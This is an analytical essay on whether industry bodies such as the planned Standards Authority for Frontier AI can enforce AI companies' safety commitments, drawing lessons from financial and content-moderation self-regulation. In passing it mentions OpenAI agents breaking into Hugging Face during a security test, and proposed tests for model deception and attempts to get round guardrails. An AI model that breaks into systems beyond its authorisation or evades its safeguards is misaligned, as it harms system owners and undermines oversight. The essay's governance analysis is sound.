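# Industry Bodies as Enforcers of AI Safety Commitments: Lessons from Financial Self-Regulation and Content Moderation

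## Industry bodies that police their own members

In industry self-regulation, competing companies set up and fund a body that writes rules for them and checks whether they comply. In September 2026, The Information reported in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* that the three companies were planning such a body for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time), without government oversight. The plan raises the question of whether a body that AI companies run and fund can make them keep their safety commitments.

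A safety commitment is a company's promise about its own conduct, such as testing a model for dangerous capabilities before releasing it or reporting an accident. According to Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, the planners of the new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private body that polices US brokerage firms. FINRA works under a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but SAFA, as planned, would have no overseer. Other industries have tried private policing for decades, some with a government behind them and some without, and most of the evidence on SAFA's prospects comes from their record.

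### Why competitors would police one another

A shared reputation can lead competitors to police each other, even though checking a rival costs money and being checked by one exposes secrets. When outsiders cannot tell a careful firm from a careless one, an accident at either damages both. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) treats this reputation as a commons, a resource like a fishery that every firm uses and any firm can spoil. It cites stock-market studies that measured the effect. When one drug company recalled a product, the shares of 50 rivals fell by 1 percent as a group. When Ford or Chrysler recalled cars, General Motors lost more than the company that issued the recall. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, American operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect members' plants because, as its first chairman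 put it, "Each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee."

Barnett and King's data come from the US chemical industry. An accident at one chemical firm did more harm to the others after a major crisis had struck the industry, and less harm once the industry had formed a self-regulatory programme.

It is unclear how far this carries over to AI. The public has never heard of most chemical producers, whereas frontier AI has a handful of famous companies, and a customer can blame one without blaming the rest. Legislators are less likely to distinguish between companies, because one policy for a whole industry is easier to administer. An accident at one AI company does appear to have influenced its rivals. In 2026 OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. 李, in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, a Chinese summary of The Information's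 story, lists the break-in among the events that made the joint plan more urgent.

Fear of legislation can push companies to act faster than concern for their reputation. In mid-2016, social media executives were wary of building a joint database of terrorist images because "terrorist" is a contested label and they expected governments to ask for additions. By the end of the year they had announced one. *The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) recounts that, in the meantime, European Union legislators had reacted to the attacks in Paris and Brussels by threatening a law unless the companies adopted "voluntary" measures. Douek traces the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), the consortium that came to run the database, directly to that threat. A body with this origin has a built-in weakness because its founders need it to be only strong enough to prevent legislation, and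 their interest in it is likely to fade when the threat does. The pressure on the AI companies is less clear. By Stan's account, they first wanted federal oversight and turned to a private body when a draft executive order stalled inside the Trump administration.

Governments also lack people who can do the checking. Demis Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, the July 2026 essay from which the SAFA idea grew, argued that most of the money would have to come from industry, because the body would need world-class technical staff and enough computing power for large-scale tests. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, so he has a stake in the matter. But Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, agree that the expertise is concentrated in private firms, and Nguyen and Tabassi are former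 chief AI specialists of two federal agencies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to hybrid organisations that pay more than government salaries and still hold public enforcement power. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes several competing private governance bodies, on the theory that competition would produce better methods of oversight.

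These arguments support funding the body with industry money and paying its staff private-sector salaries. Neither requires the companies to govern the body, because a legislature could collect the same money as a fee and give it to people the companies did not choose.

A private body can also work across borders where a national regulator has no authority, and Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* presents such gaps as a reason for business to step in. But as *Beyond Training* (2026) notes, a self-regulatory body can bind its members but not a company that stays out, or someone who modifies a model whose weights anyone can download.

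### Why they might only appear to

Merely appearing to police members can satisfy most of these motives, because reputation depends on what outsiders believe and a legislature may hold off on new rules after just an announcement.

The chemical industry is the best-studied case. Its trade association began a programme called Responsible Care in 1989, which Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, describes as a response to the industry's bad public image. Barnett and King found that self-regulation reduced the damage one firm's accident did to the others. They also count King and Lenox's study of Responsible Care, *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), among those that found no evidence that such schemes limit members' harmful practices, even though the schemes benefit the firms. Responsible Care may therefore have repaired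 the industry's reputation without repairing much else. Because the programme had no sanctions, it provides little evidence about bodies that can fine their members.

According to a long-standing economic argument, voluntary pacts should collapse because each firm gains when the others comply but saves money by not complying itself. The political economist Elinor Ostrom showed through studies of fisheries, forests and aquifers that such pacts can last if the people who share the resource can negotiate common rules, observe whether others comply, and enforce compliance. An industry body that only negotiates rules meets just the easiest of these conditions.

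Even a body built to observe its members can fail to do so. Yahoo and Google helped found the Global Network Initiative in 2008, after scandals over their part in human rights violations in China. Its members included civil-society groups, and it audited whether companies kept their human rights commitments. The audits did not bring to light how much user data many member companies were sharing with the US government, which Edward Snowden's disclosures later revealed. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group and founding member, resigned. Douek worries that such arrangements lend decisions an unearned "patina of legitimacy". According to 李's summary, one person who had worked with an earlier AI industry body made a similar complaint about the SAFA plan, saying that companies and policymakers sometimes respond to public worry by creating a new institution.

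A less innocent possibility is that the founders enforce the rules in earnest and aim them at their competitors. The Straits Times reports in *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) that Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Gomez competes with all three companies, but his complaint is specific enough to take seriously because he accepts that AI needs guardrails and objects to who would write them.

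### Finance, content moderation and frontier AI

The oldest relevant tradition is American finance. Stock exchanges had long disciplined their own members, but thousands of dealers traded outside the exchanges. The Maloney Act of 1938 let associations of these dealers register with the SEC and enforce rules on their members. The National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) registered the following year, and in 2007 it merged with the regulatory arm of the New York Stock Exchange to form FINRA. FINRA, like NASD before it, is a self-regulatory organisation (SRO), an industry-funded body that makes and enforces rules for its members. In US finance, SROs work under a government supervisor. The statute and the supervisor came before the association in finance, which matters for the comparison with SAFA.

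Consortia for moderating online content developed with much less law around them. British internet providers founded the Internet Watch Foundation in 1996, under police pressure over illegal images of children. Technology companies formed the Tech Coalition in 2006, also to combat child sexual exploitation. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded GIFCT in 2017. The World Federation of Advertisers launched the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM) in 2019 to agree on which kinds of content advertisers should avoid funding, and closed it in 2024, days after the platform X sued. These bodies mostly judge material their members did not create. When GIFCT's members share the digital fingerprint of a video, the user who posted it stands to lose, and a member that finds a match does not have to remove it. Their history therefore offers more lessons about mistakes and secrecy than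 about making members do things they would rather not do.

Frontier AI companies began to organise in 2023, when Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit for work on AI safety and security. Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024, according to the Forum's list of announcements. In September 2026, the White House and six companies agreed to a voluntary accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reported in December that the six had since agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and that the pledges remained voluntary. SAFA would be the newest of these initiatives and the first whose founders have invoked FINRA.

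### Four kinds of body

People use "industry body" for organisations with very different powers. The column to watch is the third.

| Kind of body | What it does | What a member risks by breaking its rules | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade association | Represents and lobbies for an industry | Usually little; at most its membership | American Chemistry Council |
| Standards body | Writes specifications that firms may adopt | Losing the right to claim that it conforms | International Organization for Standardization |
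| Information-sharing consortium | Passes warnings, data or tools between firms | Losing access to what the others share | GIFCT |
| Self-regulatory organisation | Writes binding rules, inspects members and disciplines them | Fines, suspension, expulsion from the trade | FINRA |

Trade associations seldom discipline their members, partly because, as Jennifer Nash observes, a firm can get many of the benefits of an association's lobbying without joining. Nash finds that the associations that did impose environmental codes were in industries that the public saw as unsafe, untrustworthy or lacking in self-control. Antitrust law is another obstacle. In many industries, Barnett and King note, it forbids a central body from controlling and punishing member firms, which leaves loose arrangements that rely on firms' willingness to comply.

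The Frontier Model Forum is a trade association for US tax purposes, but according to its *Our mission*, it does not lobby. Its members fund it through fees, and their representatives sit on its board. Its most concrete work is information sharing. Under a March 2025 agreement described in its *FMF Information Sharing*, members tell one another about flaws in models, threats to them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The Forum also publishes guidance, such as a scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques that get round a model's safeguards). *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* opened the scale to public comment until 21 December 2026. SAFA is named as a standards body and its declared model is an SRO, but its planners have not set out what it could do to a member that broke a rule.

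### What to ask of an industry body

*Enforcement* means finding, judging and penalizing breaches of a rule, as when FINRA examines a brokerage's records, holds a hearing and fines the firm. *Capture* is when a regulator serves the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. Credit-rating agencies were not regulators, but they show how capture works, because the companies whose bonds they graded paid their fees. A Council on Foreign Relations analysis calls this the closest analogy to AI companies funding their own evaluators.

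*Opacity* is the state in which outsiders cannot learn enough about a body's rules and decisions to judge them. When Douek wrote in 2020, nobody outside GIFCT knew what its database contained or which company had added a given item. *Error correction* is how a body finds its wrong decisions, reverses them and keeps them from recurring. For example, a platform restores a news report that it had removed as propaganda, and the consortium deletes the report's fingerprint so that other members stop removing copies. *Accountability* is the duty to explain decisions to someone outside who can impose consequences. FINRA, for example, must submit its rules to the SEC, which can reject them. Publishing a report is not accountability if no reader can act on it, but opacity makes accountability much harder and lets capture go unnoticed.

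These terms lead to questions that one can put to FINRA, to GIFCT or to SAFA:

1. Can anyone show that a member broke a rule? A promise to release models "responsibly" gives an investigator nothing to prove. A promise to wait 30 days does.
2. Can the body find the breach itself, or does it depend on what the company chooses to tell it?
3. Can it punish the member, and does the punishment still bite if the member can resign?
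4. Can a company or a member of the public appeal against a wrong decision and get it reversed?
5. Can outsiders see the rules, the decisions and the reasons, as far as security allows?
6. Do the people who judge the case owe their posts or their future jobs to the members?
7. Is the punishment lawful? When competitors agree to penalise another competitor, they may be breaking antitrust law.
8. Who steps in if the body fails? A *backstop* is a government power that takes over, or punishes, when self-regulation does not work. Brokerage firms have the SEC behind FINRA, and the reported plan for SAFA includes no equivalent.

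## What the frontier AI industry bodies can do today

Of the bodies that frontier AI companies have planned or set up, only the Frontier Model Forum is operating, and nothing it has published gives it the power to investigate or penalise a member. SAFA might eventually have such powers, but it is still only a plan. The remaining arrangements are pledges that companies signed at summits and meetings with politicians, and no institution enforces them.

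### The Frontier Model Forum

The members of the Frontier Model Forum are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. To join, a company must be able to develop or deploy frontier models at scale, and it must commit to taking part in the Forum's work and helping to fund it for at least three years. The Forum's *Membership* sets stricter safety conditions than one might expect of a trade association. An applicant must publicly acknowledge that frontier models pose risks to public safety and society, publish its guidelines for assessing and reducing those risks, and support safety research, including third-party evaluations. It must also provide evidence of safety reviews that cover a model's whole life and "may lead to the delay or suspension of model deployment."

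An enforcer could use that last condition, since a company whose reviewers had no authority to delay a launch would fail it. But the Forum applies the condition when a company joins. Its membership terms mention no later check on whether the reviews still happen and no procedure for removing a company that has dropped them. Under these terms, a member that abandoned its safety reviews in its second year would still owe the Forum money and attendance for a third year, but would face no other consequence.

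The people who would have to act against such a member work for the member companies. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists a board of six, one from each company, four of whom hold policy or external-affairs posts, such as OpenAI's head of national security policy. The founders had meant to include some outsiders. In the Forum's founding text, *Our purpose*, they promised a charter and an advisory board drawn from "a diversity of backgrounds and perspectives", with the board to be in place within months. In 2024 the Forum still described a global advisory board as a future plan. Its current account of its governance mentions only the executive director, Chris Meserole, and the board of members' representatives. The Forum does not appear to have published a charter or bylaws, so a private document might allow the board to expel a member. But an unpublished rule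 would do little to deter anyone, and outsiders could not tell whether the board had ever used it.

The organisation's operating revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025, or about half a million dollars per member. That is enough for a small staff to convene experts and write guidance, but hardly enough for the large-scale testing that Hassabis has in mind for a standards body.

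Research money comes from the separate AI Safety Fund, a $12 million fund that the Forum's four founding companies and several philanthropic donors started in late 2023. It gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025, which leaves less than $3 million. One grantee, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, used its grant to build a 322-question test, with original micrographs in many of the questions, that measures how well a model can help troubleshoot laboratory work on viruses. Safety teams, regulators and academics can use it. Any body that wanted to enforce a rule about dangerous capabilities would need tests like this one, and paying for them may turn out to be the Forum's most useful contribution to enforcement.

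The fund's grants bind only their recipients, however. The Forum's membership terms do not require companies to put their models through the tests that the fund paid for, or to publish the scores. The fund has also moved closer to the companies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organisation, managed it at first, but the Forum took over after the institute announced in June 2025 that it was winding down.

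### What members may do with each other's secrets

The information-sharing agreement that all six members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025 is the closest the Forum comes to binding them. The Forum had already shared information informally, alerting researchers at the other companies when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI published reports on people misusing its models. *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes about a year of work with the companies' experts and lawyers to settle what they could share and under what legal protection. Sharing is voluntary, so a company that discovers a dangerous capability in its own model may warn the others but breaks no rule if it doesn't.

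According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update*, by February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols, and the Forum planned to try the same with frontier companies outside its membership. The Forum did not publish how much members had shared or which ones had shared it, so outsiders cannot tell whether a given member shares generously or only receives information.

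The agreement is much stricter about what a company does with the information it receives. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, an issue brief of May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, including improving threat detection, strengthening safeguards, designing evaluations and fixing flaws in the recipient's own systems. All nine concern safety or security work, and none covers a complaint against the company that supplied the information. If a member learned through this channel that a rival had released a model with a serious flaw, it could use the information to protect its own models, but using it as evidence against the rival would fall outside the nine uses.

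This is deliberate, and the reasoning is fairly persuasive. The Forum argues in the brief that sharing depends on trust, and that its value "erodes quickly" if participants fear that what they disclose will lead to a regulatory penalty, a competitive disadvantage or a lawsuit. The Forum therefore keeps sharing separate from *incident reporting*, by which it means formally notifying a government body or other authority of a serious event, usually under a legal duty. It warns against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger such duties, because companies would respond by sharing less.

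If that is right, the Forum could not simply become an enforcer. Members have been candid with it on the understanding that what they say won't be used against them, and they could no longer count on that if the Forum had the power to punish them. An enforcement body would need a separate way to get information.

Meserole (2026), in *The AI Security Landscape*, his testimony to a House subcommittee on 4 June, advised policymakers to strengthen existing information-sharing channels, arguing that this would be faster and more effective than "standing up new institutions from scratch." Six weeks later, Hassabis proposed a new institution. According to 李, the planners of SAFA want a mechanism that has more power to act than the Forum and can take a direct part in testing.

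### The Seoul commitments of 2024

Governments had already tried collecting promises from the companies. In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul that Britain and South Korea hosted. The list has since grown to 20. Signatories outside the Forum include Cohere of Canada, Mistral of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI of China.

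Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework would define the thresholds at which severe risks from a model would become intolerable and explain how the company would keep risks below them. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds.

That pledge goes further than any other in this section, but it is close to unenforceable because each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether its own safeguards are good enough. The commitments name nobody who could overrule that judgement and set no penalty for breaking a promise or missing a deadline. Their main effect has been to make published safety frameworks standard at the large laboratories. The Forum has built one of its four workstreams around these frameworks and has issued technical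 reports on how to implement them.

### Hassabis's proposal of July 2026

Hassabis published his essay on 14 July 2026, according to 金融界's Chinese financial news report *谷歌、OpenAI与Anthropic据称推进组建AI安全标准机构，暂定名前沿AI标准局* (2026). The body he described was considerably stronger than anything the companies have agreed to since. It would be a public-private partnership or a self-regulatory organisation under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers on its board.

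The body would first decide whom its rules covered by choosing a set of benchmarks, which it would update regularly. Any model that scored above certain thresholds would count as "Frontier-class", whatever its country of origin and whether or not its developer had released the weights. Smaller models from startups and universities would be exempt. The body would encourage companies with frontier models to publish technical details, keep up strong internal security, vet key staff and fund safety research properly.

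At first, companies would voluntarily share each frontier model with the body for review up to 30 days before release. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with national security tests. The assessments would cover skill in cyberattacks and biology, and could also look for signs of deception and attempts by the model to get around its safety guardrails. The laboratories would at first have a say in designing the tests. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret so that companies could not train their models to pass. Once the procedure had proved "effective and robust", frontier models would have to pass it before being deployed in the United States.

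Almost all of the enforcement power lies in that final step, because a company that skipped the review before then would lose nothing. Hassabis suggests that being named a Frontier Lab would carry prestige, but a company would earn the name by building a model that clears the benchmarks and keep it whether or not it submitted the model for review, so the incentive would reward capability regardless of conduct. Hassabis also doesn't specify who would decide that the procedure had proved itself, so the voluntary stage has no end date. Only the government, not a private body, can bar a product from the American market, so the proposal depends on federal involvement, which is why losing it matters so much.

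### From a federal body to SAFA

李 recounts that the White House considered a regulator run jointly with industry and drafted an executive order. The effort stalled after Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia publicly opposed it. This fits Stan's account that the draft lacked support inside the administration, since opposition from two of the industry's most powerful people would give doubters there a reason to hold back.

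The White House then told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards within the industry before the government became further involved. The SAFA plan therefore lacks an overseer partly because of the government, which matters when judging the companies' motives, and the planners may see the body as a first stage. On 15 September OpenAI publicly confirmed that it was working with the other two on a standards body, as The Straits Times reported, and nine days later The Information published the details of SAFA.

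Under the plan, SAFA would support third-party testing of models before deployment and write rules on how developers report safety and security incidents. It would also turn the promises that companies have already made, each in its own words, into specific standards of practice, and set the qualifications for independent auditors of models and laboratories.

These four jobs are useful. The work on earlier promises could fix the main defect of the Seoul commitments if it replaced each company's private thresholds with common ones. But all four consist of writing standards, certifying people or helping with tests, which an organisation can do without ever confronting a member. The only sanction the plan seems to imply would fall on auditors rather than members, since a body that accredits auditors can presumably withdraw the accreditation. A careless auditor would then lose business, and the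 laboratory would hire another.

The planners had yet to set out any penalties for members, and they had not settled several other questions when the story appeared:

- **Testing.** The working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the US Commerce Department, already tests frontier models. Some members of the group doubted that it had enough resources and wanted to add tests on top of its own. They had not decided how to divide the work.
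- **Coverage.** SAFA would write the criteria for which models need an evaluation. The planners expected to leave Meta and many open-source developers out of the first round, and to bring them in if their models became capable enough. Meta belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, so it would count as a frontier company in one industry body and fall outside the other.
- **Membership.** The planners had not worked out how a company joins, or whether it can leave.

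The plan does not appear to include Hassabis's condition for entering the American market, which could hardly work without a federal overseer. It keeps only the parts of the FINRA model that industry can supply by itself, which are money, expertise and a rulebook. The Information reported that the companies hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. By early December they had announced neither a launch nor a charter, although the working group had been discussing candidates for its top posts since September.

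### The Joint Commitment and its deadlines

Within a week of the SAFA report, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House agreement, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, after a meeting with President Trump. The December announcements list SpaceX, which now owns the company, in xAI's place. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Forum, did not sign.

Under the accord, each company agrees to adopt internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly whether they gain access to computer systems they should stay out of. Each company also agrees to give an internal team the authority to oversee those controls, bring in an outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board review its progress.

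The government announced no means of enforcing these commitments. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the agreement "morally binding" and praised the "tremendous self-policing" among developers. Asked about misuse, he said the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. He did not mention the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers.

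Zuckerberg and Huang, whose opposition had helped to stall the executive order, both signed the accord on behalf of their companies. Zuckerberg called it "a start". They may have signed because the accord burdened them much less than a regulator would have, which is a simpler explanation than that they changed their minds about oversight after the summer's security incidents.

The September text had no dates. On 3 December the companies met the White House's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. As a former chairman of the SEC, he has experience of how a government agency supervises a self-regulator. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the resulting timetable from the White House's statement. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will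 put its technical controls in place. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance.

A date makes a pledge much easier to check. On 1 January, anyone with access to the facts will be able to tell whether a given company has hired an auditor. But as Stan points out, the timetable does not set a date by which auditors must finish their work. Auditors are also due a month before the standards, so for the first weeks there may be little to audit against. Each company writes its own standards, and the board committee may meet before they exist. SAFA, which is supposed to certify auditors, will probably not be able to certify any by the time companies have to choose them.

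Reports disagree about whether the deadlines are binding. Stan describes the pledges as voluntary, while LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. If there is no consequence, the two descriptions differ little in practice.

The task force could in principle follow up, but it has little time. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October and had 120 days to work out how the government should handle AI. It has commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and the control and accountability of models. Counted from the charter's adoption, the 120 days end in mid-February 2027, about two weeks after the last of the companies'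 deadlines. If the task force disbands then, someone else will have to ask the companies whether they complied.

### The Dumfries House Principles

Another set of pledges, the Dumfries House Principles, followed within days of the new timetable. The signatories include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI. The Ditchley Foundation, a British non-profit that hosts conferences on relations with the United States, drafted the principles after King Charles III brought the parties together in Scotland. The ten principles commit developers to models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design" and to keeping humans in control. They also cover the environment, fairness and human dignity. LaCasse reports that it is unclear whether the principles are binding.

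The principles are far more general than the Joint Commitment. An investigator could determine whether a company hired an auditor in December, but would struggle to determine whether its model was honest by design. The principles may still matter because critics can quote them back at the signatories.

### The arrangements compared

Of the arrangements in the table, only Hassabis's proposal provides for a penalty, and it is the only one that nobody has adopted. Some US states can fine companies that break safety rules, but legislatures wrote those rules and the industry bodies have no part in applying them.

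| Arrangement | Members | Rules | Checks | Penalties | Publication | Supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum (at work since 2023) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Conditions for joining; limits on the use of shared information | Evidence at admission; none stated afterwards | None stated | Guidance and annual reports; shared information stays confidential | None stated |
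| Seoul commitments (2024) | 20 companies | Set risk thresholds; hold back a model that cannot stay below them | Each company judges its own models | None stated | Each company's safety framework | None stated |
| Hassabis's proposal (July 2026, not adopted) | Any developer whose model passes set benchmarks | Review up to 30 days before release, voluntary at first | Tests by the body, federal agencies and National Laboratories | Later, no US deployment without a pass | Technical details of models encouraged; none stated for test results | Federal government |
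| SAFA (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as founders; others undecided | Standards for testing, incident reports and auditors, still to be written | Third-party tests and certified auditors; own testing undecided | None stated | None stated | None, according to the reported plan |
| Joint Commitment (September 2026) | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI/SpaceX | Internal controls, internal team, external auditor, board review | The auditor and the board committee | None stated | Roadmap for controls; none stated for audit results | White House task force meets the companies; no powers over them stated |
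| Dumfries House Principles (December 2026) | Several developers, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI | Ten general principles | None stated | None stated | None stated | None stated |

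## Writing a commitment so that a breach can be shown

SAFA's planners want to turn the companies' earlier promises into specific standards. Most of that work is drafting, and how the standards are drafted limits what an enforcer can do later, because an investigator can prove a breach only if the standard is definite.

### The parts of a checkable rule

A rule that a stranger can check has six parts:

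1. a defined subject, so that nobody can argue afterwards that a particular model fell outside the rule
2. a required act that either happened or did not
3. a deadline
4. the evidence that will settle whether the company met it
5. a list of exceptions, since a company can otherwise invent one when it needs it
6. an author other than the party bound, who also controls amendments

Most AI pledges have two or three of these. The Joint Commitment requires each company to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, which gives a required act and a deadline. But Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO* that the accord does not define who may carry out an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. An auditor could help design a company's safety controls, review a small part of them and issue a favourable report, and the company might still have kept its promise.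 The gap is real, although Desai runs a business that sells accredited assessments and would profit from a stricter definition.

### Numbers and principles in finance

US brokerage firms are subject to both very exact and very vague rules, and the net capital rule is one of the exact ones. It requires a firm to keep enough liquid assets to pay its customers if the firm fails. Under the SEC's basic method, a firm's debts may not exceed 15 times its net capital, which is roughly its net worth after deductions for assets that it could not sell quickly at full price. A firm with $1 million of net capital may owe up to $15 million. If it owes $16 million, it is in breach, whatever its intentions, and FINRA's Rule 4110 requires it to suspend business until it complies again. The rule has all six parts, including the outside author, since the SEC wrote the ratio and FINRA checks it.

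Firms can dispute how to calculate even a numerical requirement, though. By 2011 the brokerage MF Global had financed billions of dollars of European government bonds through agreements that accountants treated as sales, and it held little capital against them. FINRA decided that the firm still carried the risk, so the bonds had to count in its capital ratio and it had to hold more capital. MF Global objected to the SEC, lost, and added the capital about two months before it collapsed. A rule that covers AI models above a benchmark score would be open to similar disputes over which version of a model the developer tested and with which tools.

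FINRA routinely enforces its Rule 2010 even though the rule has almost none of the six parts. It requires a firm to observe "high standards of commercial honor and just and equitable principles of trade", wording no more precise than the Dumfries House promise of models that are honest by design.

FINRA can enforce Rule 2010's broad requirement of "just and equitable principles of trade" because hearing panels decide disputed cases and give written reasons, the SEC reviews them on appeal, and later panels follow the earlier decisions. Over the decades, the phrase has acquired a fairly settled meaning. A breach of any other FINRA rule also breaches Rule 2010. Where no other rule applies, FINRA must show unethical conduct or bad faith in the person's business dealings, which need not involve securities. For example, the SEC upheld discipline against a broker who had used a colleague's credit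 card without permission. In *Heath v. SEC* (2009), an investment banker disciplined under the New York Stock Exchange's nearly identical rule for passing on a client's confidential information argued that the rule was too vague to give him fair warning. A federal appeals court disagreed because anyone in that business knew that bankers must keep clients' information confidential.

That case also relied on a shared norm that a new AI body would lack. Bankers had agreed about client confidentiality long before anyone litigated it, whereas AI developers do not agree on what counts as an adequate safeguard against, for example, help with biological weapons. SAFA would also have no past decisions to follow, so the first company it charged under a broad principle could fairly complain that nobody had known what the principle meant. It would make sense for SAFA to begin with a few narrow rules,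 backed by a broad one to catch evasions. A company that gave reviewers a deliberately weakened model and then waited out its 30 days would have complied with the waiting period, and only a broad rule like Rule 2010 would cover its conduct.

### GIFCT's borrowed definition

GIFCT's members wanted to share fingerprints of terrorist images and videos, but they had no common definition of terrorism, and governments have never agreed on one either. They therefore used the United Nations Security Council's consolidated sanctions list. Material qualified if it came from a person or group on the list and fell into a category such as glorifying attacks, recruiting or showing graphic violence against defenceless people. The list was useful because it came from outside the industry, anyone could read it, and a group was either on it or not.

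The Security Council's terrorism listings concentrate on al-Qaeda, Islamic State and the Taliban and hardly cover far-right violence, and the database had the same gaps. Critics objected that it would consist mostly of Islamist material, so its mistakes would fall mainly on Muslim and Arabic-speaking users, including people documenting war crimes.

In March 2019 a white supremacist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed the attack on Facebook. The gunman belonged to no listed group, so GIFCT's definition did not cover the video, but members shared its fingerprints anyway. GIFCT then set up a protocol for sharing footage that an attacker or accomplice produces during an attack, regardless of the attacker's affiliation. It first used the protocol that October, after the attack on a synagogue in Halle, Germany. In July 2021 it widened the definition again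 to include attackers' manifestos, publications that carry a terrorist group's branding, and links to terrorist material.

Each change made the definition fairer but harder to apply. Checking a name against a list takes a minute, but deciding whether a document is a manifesto takes judgement, and GIFCT has no tribunal whose published reasons could settle the next case. A list of AI benchmarks would also become outdated, so Hassabis would revise the tests, perhaps quarterly, and replace old ones. The benchmarks could still miss a capability until somebody misused it. GIFCT's members improvised when they faced a similar gap. An AI body could instead write its emergency procedure in advance, specifying who may add a model to the list overnight and how long it may stay there.

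### Scoring the White House promises

In 2023 the Biden White House collected eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) assessed whether the 16 companies had kept them. The commitments lacked much of the detail needed to judge this, so the researchers first split them into 30 yes-or-no indicators and defined what would count as a yes. For the promise to empower trust and safety teams, for example, they checked whether a company identifies such a team and whether its documents show that the team has adequate resources or the authority to address risks.

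Two researchers then used a rubric to score every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all, based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 75.6 percent of the judgements and gave opposite answers on the rest, which the whole group settled by discussion. The paper attributes much of this disagreement to the wording of the commitments and the uneven detail of the companies' documents. An enforcer would have the same disagreements with a company's lawyer.

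The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83.3 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13.3 percent. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74.4 percent and the other ten companies 40.7 percent. Forum membership may not explain this gap, because the members also build the largest models, for which the White House mainly wrote the promises, and all six were among the first seven companies to sign.

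Some high scores mean little. Companies averaged 92.2 percent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because firms that make neither passed automatically. The lowest average, 17 percent, was for protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and eleven companies scored zero on that commitment. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9 percent, but the company scores it reports average 17 percent.)

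A zero does not prove a breach, however, because it means that the researchers found no public evidence of compliance, and only one of the eight commitments obliged companies to publish anything. The White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023) asked companies to limit access to the weights to staff who need it, run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats and store the weights in an "appropriately secure environment." A company could do all of that, disclose nothing for good security reasons and score zero. A company could also earn a point while falling short of a commitment. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its work with two child-safety organisations, although, as the paper notes, encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

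The figures therefore measure how much companies disclosed, not how many promises they broke. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify what evidence would show completion, fit the kind of company that signs them, and require a public report, for instance six months later.

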